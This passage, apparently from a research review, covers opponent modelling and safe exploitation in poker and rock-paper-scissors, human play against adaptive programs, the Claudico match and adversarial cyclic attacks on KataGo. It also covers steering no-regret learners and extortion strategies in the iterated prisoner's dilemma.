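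Johanson and Bowling prove that, when *P*max is 1, the formula is equivalent to adding up to *s* imaginary observations to each situation and preparing for the most damaging ones possible. Their experiments set *s* to 1, which gives real observations much more weight. With that value, the program in the bluffing example would change its strategy after six decisions.

In tests with a million hands, this version no longer lost profit as trust increased. Two others that withheld full trust until a situation had come up about ten times also avoided this loss. A version that trusted the model fully after one observation did lose profit, so noisy frequencies, as well as gaps in the data, had reduced the restricted response's profit. With just 100 or 1,000 hands, a data-biased response gained very little but also took on little extra risk.

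In these tests, every observed hand showed both players' cards, an advantage the program would not have in real poker. If it saw only the cards revealed at showdown, it would need more hands to reach the same level of trust.

### Mistakes late in a game

Computing a restricted response for a whole game is impractical in very large games, so programs such as Pluribus look ahead only a limited distance. Earlier exploitative versions of this search assumed that the opponent would play perfectly beyond that distance, so they could not plan for later mistakes.

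Milec and colleagues removed this assumption. Their method simulates two copies of the game, one in which the opponent follows the model and one in which the opponent plays freely. At the limit of the search, each free player picks from a small set of strategies for the rest of the game, much as in Pluribus, while the modelled opponent continues to follow the model.

The difference shows in Battleships on a two-by-two board, where each player hides one ship that covers a single square. The opponent always leaves the top-left square until last, so hiding the ship there guarantees a win. The earlier method found this plan only when its search covered at least three of the opponent's future moves, while the new method found it when its search covered one.

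In Leduc poker, they compared the two methods as pure best responses, with no protection against a wrong model. Against an opponent who only checked or folded in the first round and only bet or called in the second, the new method won an average of 2.3 per hand and the earlier one 1.0. Against an opponent who played the first round the same way but folded to bets in the second, the new method won 4.2 and the earlier one 1.0. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, the new method averaged 2.54 and the earlier one 2.48. The new method's large gains therefore depend on opponents whose worst mistakes come late.

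The method must be given a finished opponent model because it does not learn one. Its protection depends on the set of strategies it considers. In Leduc, the program considered only two strategies for the rest of a hand, one very passive and one very aggressive, so it could not produce an unexploitable strategy even when it gave the opponent model no weight.

### Risking only what the opponent gives away

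A strategy with an exploitability of 100 mbb could lose an average of 100 big blinds over 1,000 hands to an opponent who fully exploited it. Restricted responses limit the loss per hand but, unlike safe exploitation, do not guarantee the value of the game.

Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm found a way to keep that guarantee. As Milec and colleagues summarise it, the player tracks the profit from the opponent's mistakes and risks no more than that amount. A program can do this by keeping a balance, *k*:

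1. It starts with *k* = 0.
2. Before each game, it considers only strategies with an exploitability of *k* or less, and plays the one that earns the most against its opponent model.
3. After the game, it works out the average payoff of its strategy against what the opponent did. It adds this payoff to *k* and subtracts the value of the game, *v*.

A strategy with exploitability *k* earns an expected payoff of at least *v* − *k*, so the balance cannot fall below zero. After *T* games, the program's expected total payoff is *T* × *v* plus the balance, so it is at least the *T* × *v* that an equilibrium strategy guarantees.

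The average in the third step removes luck. Suppose a program instead risks whatever it has actually won at rock-paper-scissors. It chooses uniformly at random in both rounds, except that it plays paper in the second if it won the first. An opponent who knows this plays scissors after losing the first round and wins the point back. This cancels the program's first-round wins, which happen a third of the time, but leaves its equally frequent first-round losses. The program therefore loses an average of 1/3 of a point over the two rounds, although equilibrium play would have broken even.

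In rock-paper-scissors, a program cannot build up a balance. At the start, it may use only a strategy with an exploitability of zero, and the only such strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability. This strategy breaks even against every opponent, so the balance stays at zero, and the program can't try to exploit an opponent without risking its own points.

Poker players do give money away. In Kuhn poker, suppose the program acts first and uses an equilibrium strategy that always bets with the king, bluffs with the jack a third of the time and always checks with the queen. An opponent who calls a bet with the jack gives away one chip. The program can add that chip to its balance, but not chips it wins through good cards.

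The program might risk the chip on a strategy that never bluffs, which earns more against people who call too much. If this strategy also calls with two thirds of its queens after checking, its exploitability is 1/18 of a chip per hand, so one gift covers the risk for 18 hands. Against an opponent who calls every bet and otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy, it earns 1/9 of a chip more per hand than the program's original strategy.

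The program cannot safely exploit some habits. Calling with every queen loses nothing against equilibrium play, so an opponent with only that habit never adds to the balance, and the program can never start to exploit the calls. Hidden cards also limit exploitation, because the program can count only the smallest gift consistent with what it saw if it is to keep its guarantee.

### Feigned weakness

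An opponent can pretend to have a weakness and change strategy once the program tries to exploit it. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program plays uniformly at random for 100 rounds while it counts the opponent's moves, and the opponent deliberately plays rock 50 times, paper 25 times and scissors 25 times. The opponent breaks even on average during these rounds. The program then switches to paper, the best response to those counts, and the opponent switches to scissors.

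If the program keeps adding moves to the same count, paper remains its best response until the opponent has played scissors 13 more times, and the program loses all 13 rounds. The mixture of two thirds paper and one third rock would still lose, but only an average of 1/3 of a point per round.

Under the balance method, an opponent cannot come out ahead on average by playing badly at first to lure the program into a trap. In rock-paper-scissors, the program never leaves uniform play, so the opponent has nothing to exploit. In Kuhn poker, an opponent could call with jacks as bait, but each call costs a chip, and the program later risks no more than the chips it has received.

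### Waiting for clear evidence

Ganzfried proposed in 2023 that a program play an equilibrium strategy for a fixed number of rounds and then test whether the opponent appears to be doing the same. The test checks the frequencies of the opponent's moves and whether each move is independent of the previous ones. If the opponent passes, the program keeps to equilibrium play for the rest of the match; otherwise it switches to best responses against a model of the opponent, which it continues to update.

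Ganzfried applied the test to records of 500 people who had each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer. It rejected uniform random play for 195 players (39%), when chance alone would account for at most 25 players. Of the 195, 27 failed on move frequencies and 178 failed on independence, including 10 who failed on both. For most of these players, a program that only counted moves would have missed the pattern the test detected.

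Ganzfried concludes that the other 61% were following the random strategy, but 50 rounds are too few to show this. A player who independently chose rock 50% of the time and the other moves 25% each would pass the randomness test about half the time. The proposed program would then stop looking for weaknesses in a player from whom it could win an average of 0.25 per round.

The test protects mainly against mistaking luck for a weakness. It protects less against deception, because an opponent who feigns an obvious weakness during the first phase will fail the test and trigger a best response. Ganzfried did not run the exploitative program itself.

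Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, combine statistical evidence with a limit on exploitability. Their program, described in July 2026, repeats these steps during a match:

1. It groups similar situations and records how often the opponent takes each action.
2. It calculates a range of plausible values for each frequency, using a method that remains valid however often the program checks the data. It treats a frequency as a weakness only if the whole range lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
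3. It builds a cautious model from the end of the range nearest to equilibrium. If the equilibrium calling rate is 50% and the range is 30% to 38%, the model assumes 38%.
4. It computes restricted responses at different levels of trust and calculates the exact exploitability of each one it considers.
5. It uses a response only if its exploitability is within a fixed budget.

Errors in the model can reduce the program's profit, but they cannot break the budget, because the last check does not use the model.

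Li and Huang tested the program in 800-hand matches of Leduc poker against 24 scripted opponents. Half made one or two glaring mistakes, such as folding the best possible hand when facing a bet. The other half deviated slightly from equilibrium throughout the game. The budget was 0.15 chips per hand.

| Method | Average gain over equilibrium play | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Small trial bets on a suspected weakness, then a best response if they pay | 0.034 | not reported |
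| Restricted response with trust fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response half the time, equilibrium play otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

*Chips per hand; gains are from the last fifth of each match*

The paper emphasises that the new method earned about six times as much as the one that made trial bets. However, it earned only about 8% more than a restricted response with fixed trust, and 18% of what a player with perfect knowledge would have earned. The strongest evidence for the approach is the comparison with the coin-toss method, which used the same opponent model and earned a similar amount but was nearly 14 times as exploitable.

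In another test, the opponent faked a weakness and then switched to the most damaging reply. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand with the budget and 1.25 without it.

This protection made the program slow to react. Li and Huang estimate that confirming that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires about 1,000 observations, and a match of 800 hands provides only tens for each group of situations. In a separate test, the program began exploiting one of the 12 slightly flawed opponents within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made mistakes worth at least 1.3 chips per hand, but the relevant situation arose so rarely that the program gained nothing in 800 hands.

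With a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, a perfectly informed opponent could still win an average of 120 chips over 800 hands. The exact check is practical only in small games such as Leduc.

### Saving the budget for later

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAdapt-Poker*, published in October, give a program a single budget for a whole session. The budget limits how far the program's action probabilities may move from an equilibrium strategy. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

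distance = Σ over actions of [new probability × ln(new probability / equilibrium probability)]

Larger changes use disproportionately more of the budget. If the equilibrium strategy bluffs half the time, bluffing 60% of the time uses 0.02 of the budget, and bluffing 90% of the time uses 0.37.

Before each action, the program estimates whether a change might backfire and whether the budget would be more useful later. In one test, small opportunities came early and better ones later. The program still had enough budget for 78% of the better opportunities, compared with 63% for a version that ignored future opportunities.

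Hu and colleagues compared the program with earlier methods in Leduc poker. The table shows changes in average winnings relative to equilibrium play.

| Method | Against weak opponents | Against the worst opponent for that method | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model | +0.110 | −0.185 | 0.156 |
| Restricted Nash response | +0.041 | −0.042 | 0.058 |
| Data-biased response | +0.049 | −0.054 | 0.064 |
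| StratFormer | +0.066 | −0.045 | 0.052 |
| SafeAdapt-Poker | +0.072 | −0.013 | 0.026 |

In a simplified form of no-limit hold'em, SafeAdapt-Poker gained 42.7 mbb per hand over equilibrium play and StratFormer gained 38.5, but their margins of error overlap. SafeAdapt-Poker lost much less in its worst match than StratFormer did. When an opponent showed one style as bait and then switched, SafeAdapt-Poker needed about 12 hands to start gaining again, compared with 42 for a program that relied on action counts.

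The mathematical guarantee is much looser than these results. If the program can win or lose at most *U* in a session and the budget is *B*, its average result can differ from the equilibrium strategy's by up to *U* × √(2*B*). Even a budget of 0.02 allows a difference of 0.2*U*. The low losses in the table therefore depend on the opponents in the test and on how well the program estimated its risks.

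Hu and colleagues also used recorded hands from human players, but only to test predictions. Using a player's history made the predictions about 7 percentage points more accurate for people who were not in the training data. None of the methods from restricted responses onwards, including SafeAdapt-Poker, played against people in these experiments, so it is unknown how much they would win from a person in a match of ordinary length.

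### Limits with more than two players

Like the equilibrium guarantee, all of these guarantees require a two-player zero-sum game. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, show that with more than two players, even recalculating a strategy during play, without trying to exploit anyone, can be unsafe. They measured the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy alone. Unchecked recalculation raised this figure by more than a small tolerance in 80% of cases in three-player Kuhn poker and 12% in three-player Leduc. They propose keeping the original strategy unless a calculation shows that the new one is acceptable. This check avoided every harmful change in their tests, but it rejected 59% of the changes from a standard method in Kuhn poker and 14% in Leduc.

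## How well people model the program they face

A program that exploits people follows rules, and an opponent who works them out can exploit the program. People have found weaknesses in some programs that normally play far better than they do, but they have also lost to programs that use only a small table of counts.

### Programs that track a player's habits

Psychologists were using computers to control zero-sum games in the 1960s, as Messick (1967) did in *Interdependent decision strategies in zero‐sum games*. In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, Brockbank and Vul (2021) had students each play 300 rounds against one of eight programs. They told the students nothing about the opponent and analysed the results of 192 students.

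Each program counted how often the player had shown one kind of habit, predicted the most common continuation and played the move that would beat it. The simplest programs kept three counts, such as how often the player had stayed, upgraded or downgraded. Others kept three counts for each of three or nine situations.

| What the program tracked | Counts | Players | Result for the players |
|---|---|---|---|
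| Player's move relative to the program's last move | 3 | 26 | Won; 22 finished ahead |
| Player's changes of move (stay, upgrade or downgrade) | 3 | 21 | Won; 17 finished ahead |
| Player's move after each of the program's moves | 9 | 28 | Won |
| Player's move after each of their own moves | 9 | 24 | No clear winner |
| Player's change of move after a win, loss or tie | 9 | 22 | No clear winner |
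| Player's move after each combination of both sides' last moves | 27 | 25 | Lost |
| Player's move after each combination of their own last two moves | 27 | 20 | Lost; 4 finished level or ahead |
| Player's change of move after each combination of last change and last outcome | 27 | 26 | Lost; 4 finished level or ahead |

The average margins ranged from about 50 wins in the players' favour to about 50 in the program's. A lead of 50 wins over 300 rounds is about 0.17 wins per round. If the program's wrong predictions split evenly between ties and losses, it must predict about 44% of moves correctly to gain that lead.

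The program that tracked reactions to wins, losses and ties could have exploited win-stay, lose-shift, but on average it gained nothing. Either the students hid the habit once it lost them points, or too few of them had it strongly enough to matter.

Brockbank and Vul also compared each program's winnings with how much their earlier study of human pairs suggested an opponent could gain by exploiting the same habit. The correlation was 0.96, which they take as a sign that people find it hardest to change the habits they show most. But the earlier estimates are higher for habits that involve more situations, even when players choose at random. So the correlation could just mean that complicated habits are harder to hide.

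The students received course credit but no money for winning. The effort they reported did not differ detectably between programs, so a loss of motivation against the hardest programs probably does not explain the results.

### Why people beat the simplest programs

A program with only three counts is easy to predict because the same count usually remains the largest from one round to the next. Suppose a player has stayed 40 times, upgraded 35 times and downgraded 25 times. The program predicts another stay, so it plays the move that beats the player's last one, such as paper after rock. A player who notices this can downgrade from rock to scissors and win. If the player keeps downgrading, they win 15 rounds in a row before the downgrades catch up with the stays.

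The program that tracks the player's move relative to the program's last move is even easier to predict. While its leading count stays the same, it either repeats one move or cycles through all three in order. A program with 27 counts can have a different leading count in each of nine situations, so its play can't be described briefly.

In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*, which reports the same experiment, Brockbank and Vul simulated 1,000 players who always stayed, always upgraded or always downgraded. Against the program that tracked moves relative to its own, about 36% of these players gained roughly 0.2 per round. Most of the others broke even, but about 10% lost every round. Brockbank and Vul conclude that the real students won by using such patterns when the patterns worked.

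It is less clear how the students beat the program that tracked changes of move. The researchers simulated players who always copied, beat or lost to the program's last move, and these players at best broke even. But they never changed their habits, whereas a person could switch to a new pattern when the program's leading count changed.

### Programs that follow a fixed rule

In the 2024 paper's other experiment, 217 students played programs that didn't respond to their habits. Each program followed a fixed rule in 90% of rounds, so a player who knew the rule could win 90% of the time.

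| What the program's next move depended on | Programs | Students' average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its own last move, or the player's | 4 | about 58% to 67% |
| The last outcome | 2 | 41% and 40% |
| The last outcome and its own last change of move | 1 | 34% |

Students discovered the simplest rules quickly. Against the two programs that reacted to outcomes, they did better than chance only in the last 100 rounds and only after a tie, so they had learned one part of a three-part rule. Zhang and colleagues found that people notice repeats more readily than the direction of a change, but this does not explain both results, because after a tie one program repeated its move and the other downgraded.

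The number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of situations a program distinguishes. A program that makes the same change of move every time can follow one of three rules: stay, upgrade or downgrade. If it chooses separately after a win, a loss and a tie, there are 3³ = 27 possible rules. If it also takes its last change of move into account, there are nine situations and 3⁹ = 19,683 possible rules.

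A player can learn each situation separately instead of testing thousands of rules one at a time. But the player first has to think of dividing the rounds by situation, and then remember what happened in each one. The students averaged 691 seconds for the whole game, or about 2.3 seconds per round, which left little time for either.

### Finding a rule and using it

A player may lose to a patterned program because they never thought of the right rule, because they considered it but didn't recognise that it fitted, or because they knew it but failed to choose the right reply. Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* by having a program called Hypothetical Minds play the same seven fixed-rule opponents.

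Hypothetical Minds uses a language model, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o in these tests, as follows:

1. The model reads the record of past rounds and writes a possible description of the opponent's rule.
2. It predicts the next move from each of the five descriptions with the best records.
3. After the opponent moves, the program updates each description's score *V* to *V* + 0.3(*r* − *V*), where *r* is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one.
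4. Once a description's score passes 0.7, the program relies on it and stops looking for others until the score falls below 0.7 again.

A description with a score of 0.50 rises to 0.65 after a correct prediction and falls to 0.05 after a wrong one. This makes recent rounds count heavily, and the program can quickly drop a description that stops working.

Like the students, Hypothetical Minds did well against most of the simple rules, only slightly better than chance against the two outcome rules, and no better than chance against the most complex rule. Cross and colleagues then gave it different kinds of help.

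| Help given to the program | Win rates against the two outcome rules |
|---|---|
| None | slightly above one third |
| An example of a different rule of the same kind | 47% and 58% |
| A hint to check whether changes of move depend on the outcome | 67% and 72% |
| The correct rule | above 80% |

A version that was given all seven rules and had to work out which one applied did almost as well as the version given the correct rule. Testing more of its own descriptions at once did not help, and making its guesses more varied made its results worse. Its main difficulty with the outcome rules was therefore thinking of the right description.

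Hypothetical Minds, however, still struggled with the most complex rule after being given its description, which was 352 words long and listed nine conditions. Knowing a rule is of limited use if the player can't do the calculation needed to apply it.

Cross and colleagues ran these tests on the program, not on people, and similar results in the two may have different causes. One of the simple opponents copied the player's last move. Students beat it easily, but the GPT-4o version of the program won less than a third of its rounds because it often described the copying incorrectly. The researchers say their explanation still needs testing on people. A direct way to test it would be to tell some students an opponent's rule and see whether they could then win.

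### Skill at reading other people

Some people might be better than others at predicting an opponent. Nguyen, Flagg and Gonzalez (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Human Decision Making*, looked for a link with theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, feel and intend. They gave 433 people recruited online a set of questionnaires and 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of three kinds of opponent:

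- 87 people played a program that always stayed after a win and upgraded after a loss;
- 96 played a program that stayed after a win but, after a loss, upgraded 80% of the time and downgraded 20% of the time;
- 250 played each other in pairs.

Participants earned two points for a win and one for a tie. They scored higher against the fully predictable program than against people, and won a larger share of rounds against either program than against people. The paper contradicts itself on whether scores differed significantly between the two programs.

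The comparison with human opponents is weak evidence of how hard people are to predict. Two people playing each other always split two points per round, so their average score is half the maximum no matter how well they predict each other. The paper's "prediction accuracy" is the share of rounds a player won, so it misses correct predictions that the player did not act on.

The questionnaires covered seven abilities and tendencies, including empathy, spatial reasoning and recursive thinking (following statements such as "Ann thinks that Ben believes..."). People who were better at recursive thinking tended to score higher against the predictable program. But Nguyen and colleagues tested seven measures against two outcomes for three groups, and 42 such tests would produce about two significant results by chance.

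A combined measure of recursive thinking, spatial reasoning and reading emotions from photographs of eyes was associated with higher scores against both the less predictable program and people. A second combined measure was associated with lower scores, but it represented mainly empathy in one group and a preference for rational thinking in the other. Twenty rounds is also a short game for measuring skill. The study gives only weak evidence that people who are good at understanding others are better at predicting programs.

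### How professionals beat Claudico

People do better when they can study a program for days. In 2007, professionals playing limit hold'em won two matches against the University of Alberta's program Polaris, lost one and tied one. An improved version beat another group of professionals the next year.

Claudico, a predecessor of Libratus, played the first human-versus-machine match at no-limit hold'em in Pittsburgh in April and May 2015, and lost to Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015), by one of Claudico's developers, explains how it lost.

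Each professional played 20,000 hands. The organisers reduced the role of luck by pairing the players and dealing each pair the same hands with the cards reversed. If Polk received aces against Claudico's kings, Les received the kings against Claudico's aces.

The professionals won by 732,713 chips, or about 92 mbb per hand. The result was statistically significant at the 90% level but not the 95% level, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes it as on the very edge of significance. Top professionals sometimes lose to each other by more, as when Kim had recently beaten another specialist by 139 mbb per hand over 15,000 hands.

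Claudico's most serious weakness concerned bets that its strategy did not cover. Like Libratus, it used a strategy for a simplified game with a limited choice of bet sizes, and it had to treat every other bet as one of those. If an opponent bet a fraction *x* of the pot, and the nearest sizes it knew were *A* and *B*, Claudico treated the bet as the smaller size, *A*, with probability

(*B* − *x*)(1 + *A*) / [(*B* − *A*)(1 + *x*)]

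and otherwise treated it as *B*. Suppose the opponent bets 100 chips into a pot of 500, so that *x* is 0.2, and the nearest sizes are no bet at all and a quarter of the pot. Claudico then ignores the bet with probability (0.05 × 1)/(0.25 × 1.2), or one sixth.

Each time Claudico rounded a bet, it played as if the pot were the wrong size, and the error could grow as the hand continued. In one hand, it held an ace and a four of the same suit and faced a bet for all its chips. It played as if it had put in about 7,000 of its 20,000 chips, when it had put in close to 10,000.

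Calling would have cost Claudico 10,000 more for a final pot of 40,000, so it needed to win only 25% of the time. If it had put in only 7,000 so far, it would have needed to win 32.5% of the time. Claudico folded, although it had about a 33% chance of beating the pair of nines its opponent held. Polk later agreed that Claudico's play would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size it assumed.

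In another hand, the opponent raised by slightly less than the smallest raise Claudico was programmed to recognize. Claudico treated the raise as a call, although the formula gave this only about a 3% chance. It later folded a strong hand after putting in about three quarters of its chips.

These mistakes were rare, but an opponent who knows about the rounding can cause more of them by choosing awkward bet sizes. Polk considered this Claudico's biggest weakness. Claudico corrected the pot size only on the river, where it calculated a new strategy during play, and Polk thought the river was the strongest part of its game.

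The professionals also questioned Claudico's huge bluffs. In one hand, it bet about 19,000 chips into a pot of 1,700 when three spades were on the table and it held none. Such a bluff works better with a spade, because the opponent is then less likely to have the flush needed to call. Claudico grouped very weak hands together in its river calculations, so it missed much of this difference.

The developers had noticed the same problem and removed the largest bets partway through the match. Kim told Ganzfried afterwards that, according to the players' analysis, those bets had been making money for Claudico. Experts may therefore recognise a weakness in theory without profiting from it.

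Ganzfried does not estimate how much of the professionals' lead came from any particular weakness in Claudico. They won about 458,000 chips in the first half of the match and about 275,000 in the second, so the totals do not show that they won faster as they learned more. Luck could easily explain the difference, and Claudico also changed during the match.

### Go programs and the cyclic attack

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and remove any group of opposing stones they completely surround. The best programs are far stronger than any person. Their opponents also can't gain an advantage from hidden information, because the whole position is visible.

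*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The trained program found the "cyclic attack", in which KataGo forms a ring of stones, fails to detect that the ring is in danger and loses it. The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move.

One of the researchers, an amateur player, learned the method himself and by 2023 had won convincingly against several superhuman programs without a computer's help during the games. He could beat them without being better at Go in general, by steering the game towards a kind of position that they evaluated incorrectly.

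KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training. As online players found new versions of the attack, the developers added those too, until a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games started from such positions. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the updated networks defended well against the original attacking program, but newly trained attackers still beat them.

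| KataGo network | Positions examined per move | Attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | Adjusted cyclic attack | 47% |
| December 2023 | 512 | Getting KataGo to give away two stones repeatedly | 91% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | New cyclic attack | 56% |

These figures do not form a trend, because the attackers and the amount of calculation differ. The attack that won 91% of games worked less well when KataGo examined more positions. But even a 47% success rate is a serious failure, because a superhuman program should almost never lose to an opponent that otherwise plays Go badly. A human expert could also reproduce the newer attacks. As of May 2024, additional training had protected KataGo from the known attack but had not removed the wider weakness.

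The programs that people learned to beat at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 also trained through self-play. Brown and Sandholm point out that these programs, like the Go programs, did not use CFR's method of comparing each action with its alternatives. A program that learns from its own games may also see few examples of a plan it would never choose, which could leave weaknesses for people to find.

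### What separates the wins from the losses

Time and shared analysis helped the professionals find Claudico's weaknesses. Two years later these were not enough against Libratus, even though Kim and Les had played in both matches. Libratus calculated exact responses to unfamiliar bets from the turn onwards and repaired some of its other gaps overnight, so the bet sizes that Claudico had handled badly were much less useful. Libratus was also a stronger player overall.

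A fixed strategy gives people time to use what they discover. Someone who learned the cyclic attack could repeat it against the same version of KataGo as often as they liked. But people must first find a weakness. Pluribus also had a fixed strategy, and the professionals did not find a way to beat it in the few thousand hands they each played.

The rock-paper-scissors programs that beat students also used fixed methods, although their predictions changed as their counts did. They chose randomly only when two counts tied, so a student who tracked the same counts could have won almost every round, as with a basic Markov program. But the students did not know the method, had only one session and had no one to compare notes with.

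Outside computation can do the hardest part of the task, which is finding the program's weakness. The Go researchers used a program to search for one, and a person then only had to understand and repeat what it found. Hypothetical Minds likewise had more trouble finding the outcome rules than using them. The weakness also has to be simple enough for a person to use. The cyclic attack is simple enough, but a rule with nine conditions may not be. Shannon's machine can be beaten in principle, but only by a player who can keep track of its whole memory.

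These cases differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most. The rock-paper-scissors experiments could test this more directly if all the students played the same opponent, with some given a day between sessions, others a shared record of past games, and others a program for analysing that record.

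## Steering people by predicting how they learn

The programs described so far predict a player's next move and reply to it. A program that can also predict how a player will react to each result can choose its moves for their effect on later rounds. An opponent can do the same to a program by feigning a weakness for it to exploit. How much anyone can earn this way depends on whether the game is zero-sum.

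### Steady losses and regret

In a zero-sum game, a player who keeps losing must have high regret, which is how much more the player would have earned by repeating the single move that was best in hindsight. Suppose a learner earns an average of *x* less per round than *v*, the value of the game. The best reply to any mixture of the opponent's moves earns at least *v* on average. At least one fixed move would therefore have averaged *v* or more against the moves the opponent actually made, so the learner's regret per round is at least *v* − (*v* − *x*) = *x*.

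For example, a learner might lose 20 points over 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors to an opponent who played rock 30 times, paper 40 times and scissors 30 times. Always playing scissors would have gained 40 − 30 = 10 points. The learner's regret is the difference between the two results, 10 − (−20) = 30 points.

A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks towards zero as the match gets longer. Even an opponent who predicts it well cannot profit from it at a steady rate forever. Hedge, one such learner, loses at most about 26 points on average in a 300-round match of rock-paper-scissors.

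People have no such guarantee. The students who finished about 50 points behind the hardest pattern-counting programs after 300 rounds had an average regret of at least 50 points, roughly twice Hedge's limit. Regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, but those programs would soon have countered a student who always played rock, so the students' high regret does not mean that they should have kept to one move.

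### Learners in other games

Low regret gives a player less protection when one side's gain is not always the other's loss. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies an "optimiser" who knows that the other player is a no-regret learner. It compares the optimiser's earnings with the Stackelberg value, the most the optimiser could earn by announcing a mixed strategy and letting the learner make the best reply. In a zero-sum game, the Stackelberg value equals the value of the game, and the optimiser cannot earn more than that in the long run.

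In other games, the Stackelberg value is at least as high as the optimiser's payoff in any Nash equilibrium, and often higher. Deng and colleagues prove that the optimiser can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner, as long as each of the learner's moves is sometimes better than the alternatives. The optimiser plays the strategy it would have announced, adjusted slightly so that the reply it prefers is clearly the learner's best. A no-regret learner must then choose that reply in nearly every round.

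Against some learners the optimiser can earn even more. The table is based on the paper's example, with the optimiser's payoff first and the learner's second. The table fixes one small payoff at 0.1, but in the paper that payoff shrinks as the match gets longer.

| | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimiser plays top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
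| **Optimiser plays bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value of this game is 0. If the optimiser announces that it will play bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is middle, and the optimiser loses 2. If it plays bottom half the time or less, it earns at most 0 whatever the learner does.

Now suppose the learner always picks the move that would have earned the most so far, starting with left. Over 1,000 rounds, the optimiser plays top 500 times and then bottom 500 times.

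| Rounds | Optimiser | Learner | Optimiser earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | top | left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | bottom | left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | bottom | right | 900 | 0 |

The optimiser earns 0.9 per round in a game with a Stackelberg value of 0. Middle is the learner's best reply to bottom, but it would have lost the learner 500 points in the first half, and middle's running total does not recover until the last round. The optimiser uses the first half to discourage the learner from playing middle, the one move that would hurt the optimiser.

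The learner finishes with 0 points and no regret, because no fixed move would have earned more than 0 over the whole match. But it does have swap regret, a stricter measure of how much more it could have earned by replacing every use of one move with another. Replacing right with middle would have earned 450 more points.

Deng and colleagues prove that the optimiser cannot beat the Stackelberg value in the long run if the learner's swap regret per round also vanishes, or if the learner has only two moves. But many standard algorithms, including Hedge, mostly choose the move with the highest total payoff so far, so an optimiser can beat that value against them in some games.

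The optimiser in this example knows the learner's payoffs. For an optimiser without that knowledge, *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which the number of rounds needed to find the best strategy to announce grows exponentially with the number of moves when the learner follows past totals. The number grows much more slowly against a learner with vanishing swap regret. Even the basic guarantee can fail when there is more than one learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) describes a game with two learners in which the optimiser earns less than the Stackelberg value.

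### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

A player can also steer a learner with a fixed rule that rewards the learner for cooperating but leaves the player with most of the gains. The usual setting is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players secretly choose to cooperate or defect in each round. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting always earns a player more in a single round, but two players who keep cooperating earn more than two who keep defecting.

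Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force its surplus to be a fixed multiple of the other's. A player's surplus is its average payoff minus 1, the payoff when both defect. In their example the multiple is 3. The extortioner looks only at the last round and cooperates with these probabilities:

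| Who cooperated last round | Payoffs (extortioner, partner) | Extortioner's surplus minus 3 × partner's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change in extortioner's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3, 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
| Extortioner only | 0, 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| Partner only | 5, 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

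The last column shows the chance that the extortioner cooperates next minus its last move, with cooperation counted as 1 and defection as 0. After both players cooperate, for example, this change is 11/13 − 1 = −4/26. In every row, the change is 1/26 of the number in the third column.

Over a long game, these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling. The third column must then average zero too, so the extortioner's surplus is three times the partner's. This holds however the partner plays. Press and Dyson reach the same result with matrix algebra, and prove that remembering more of the game gives the partner no advantage.

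If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The extortioner then averages 3.73 points per round and the partner 1.91, for surpluses of 2.73 and 0.91. If the partner always defects, the extortioner eventually stops cooperating for good and both earn 1 point per round. The partner therefore does best by always cooperating, even though the extortioner gains three points for every extra point the partner earns.

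In simulations with a multiple of 5, Press and Dyson had the partner repeatedly make small changes to its strategy that raised its own score. In every run the partner ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 while the extortioner scored 3.94. They have not proved that this always happens.

They call a partner of this kind "evolutionary" because it improves its own score without considering what the other player is doing or why. A partner with a theory of mind, in their sense, realises that the extortioner might change strategy in response to its play. Such a partner can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope of a better deal. The game then resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

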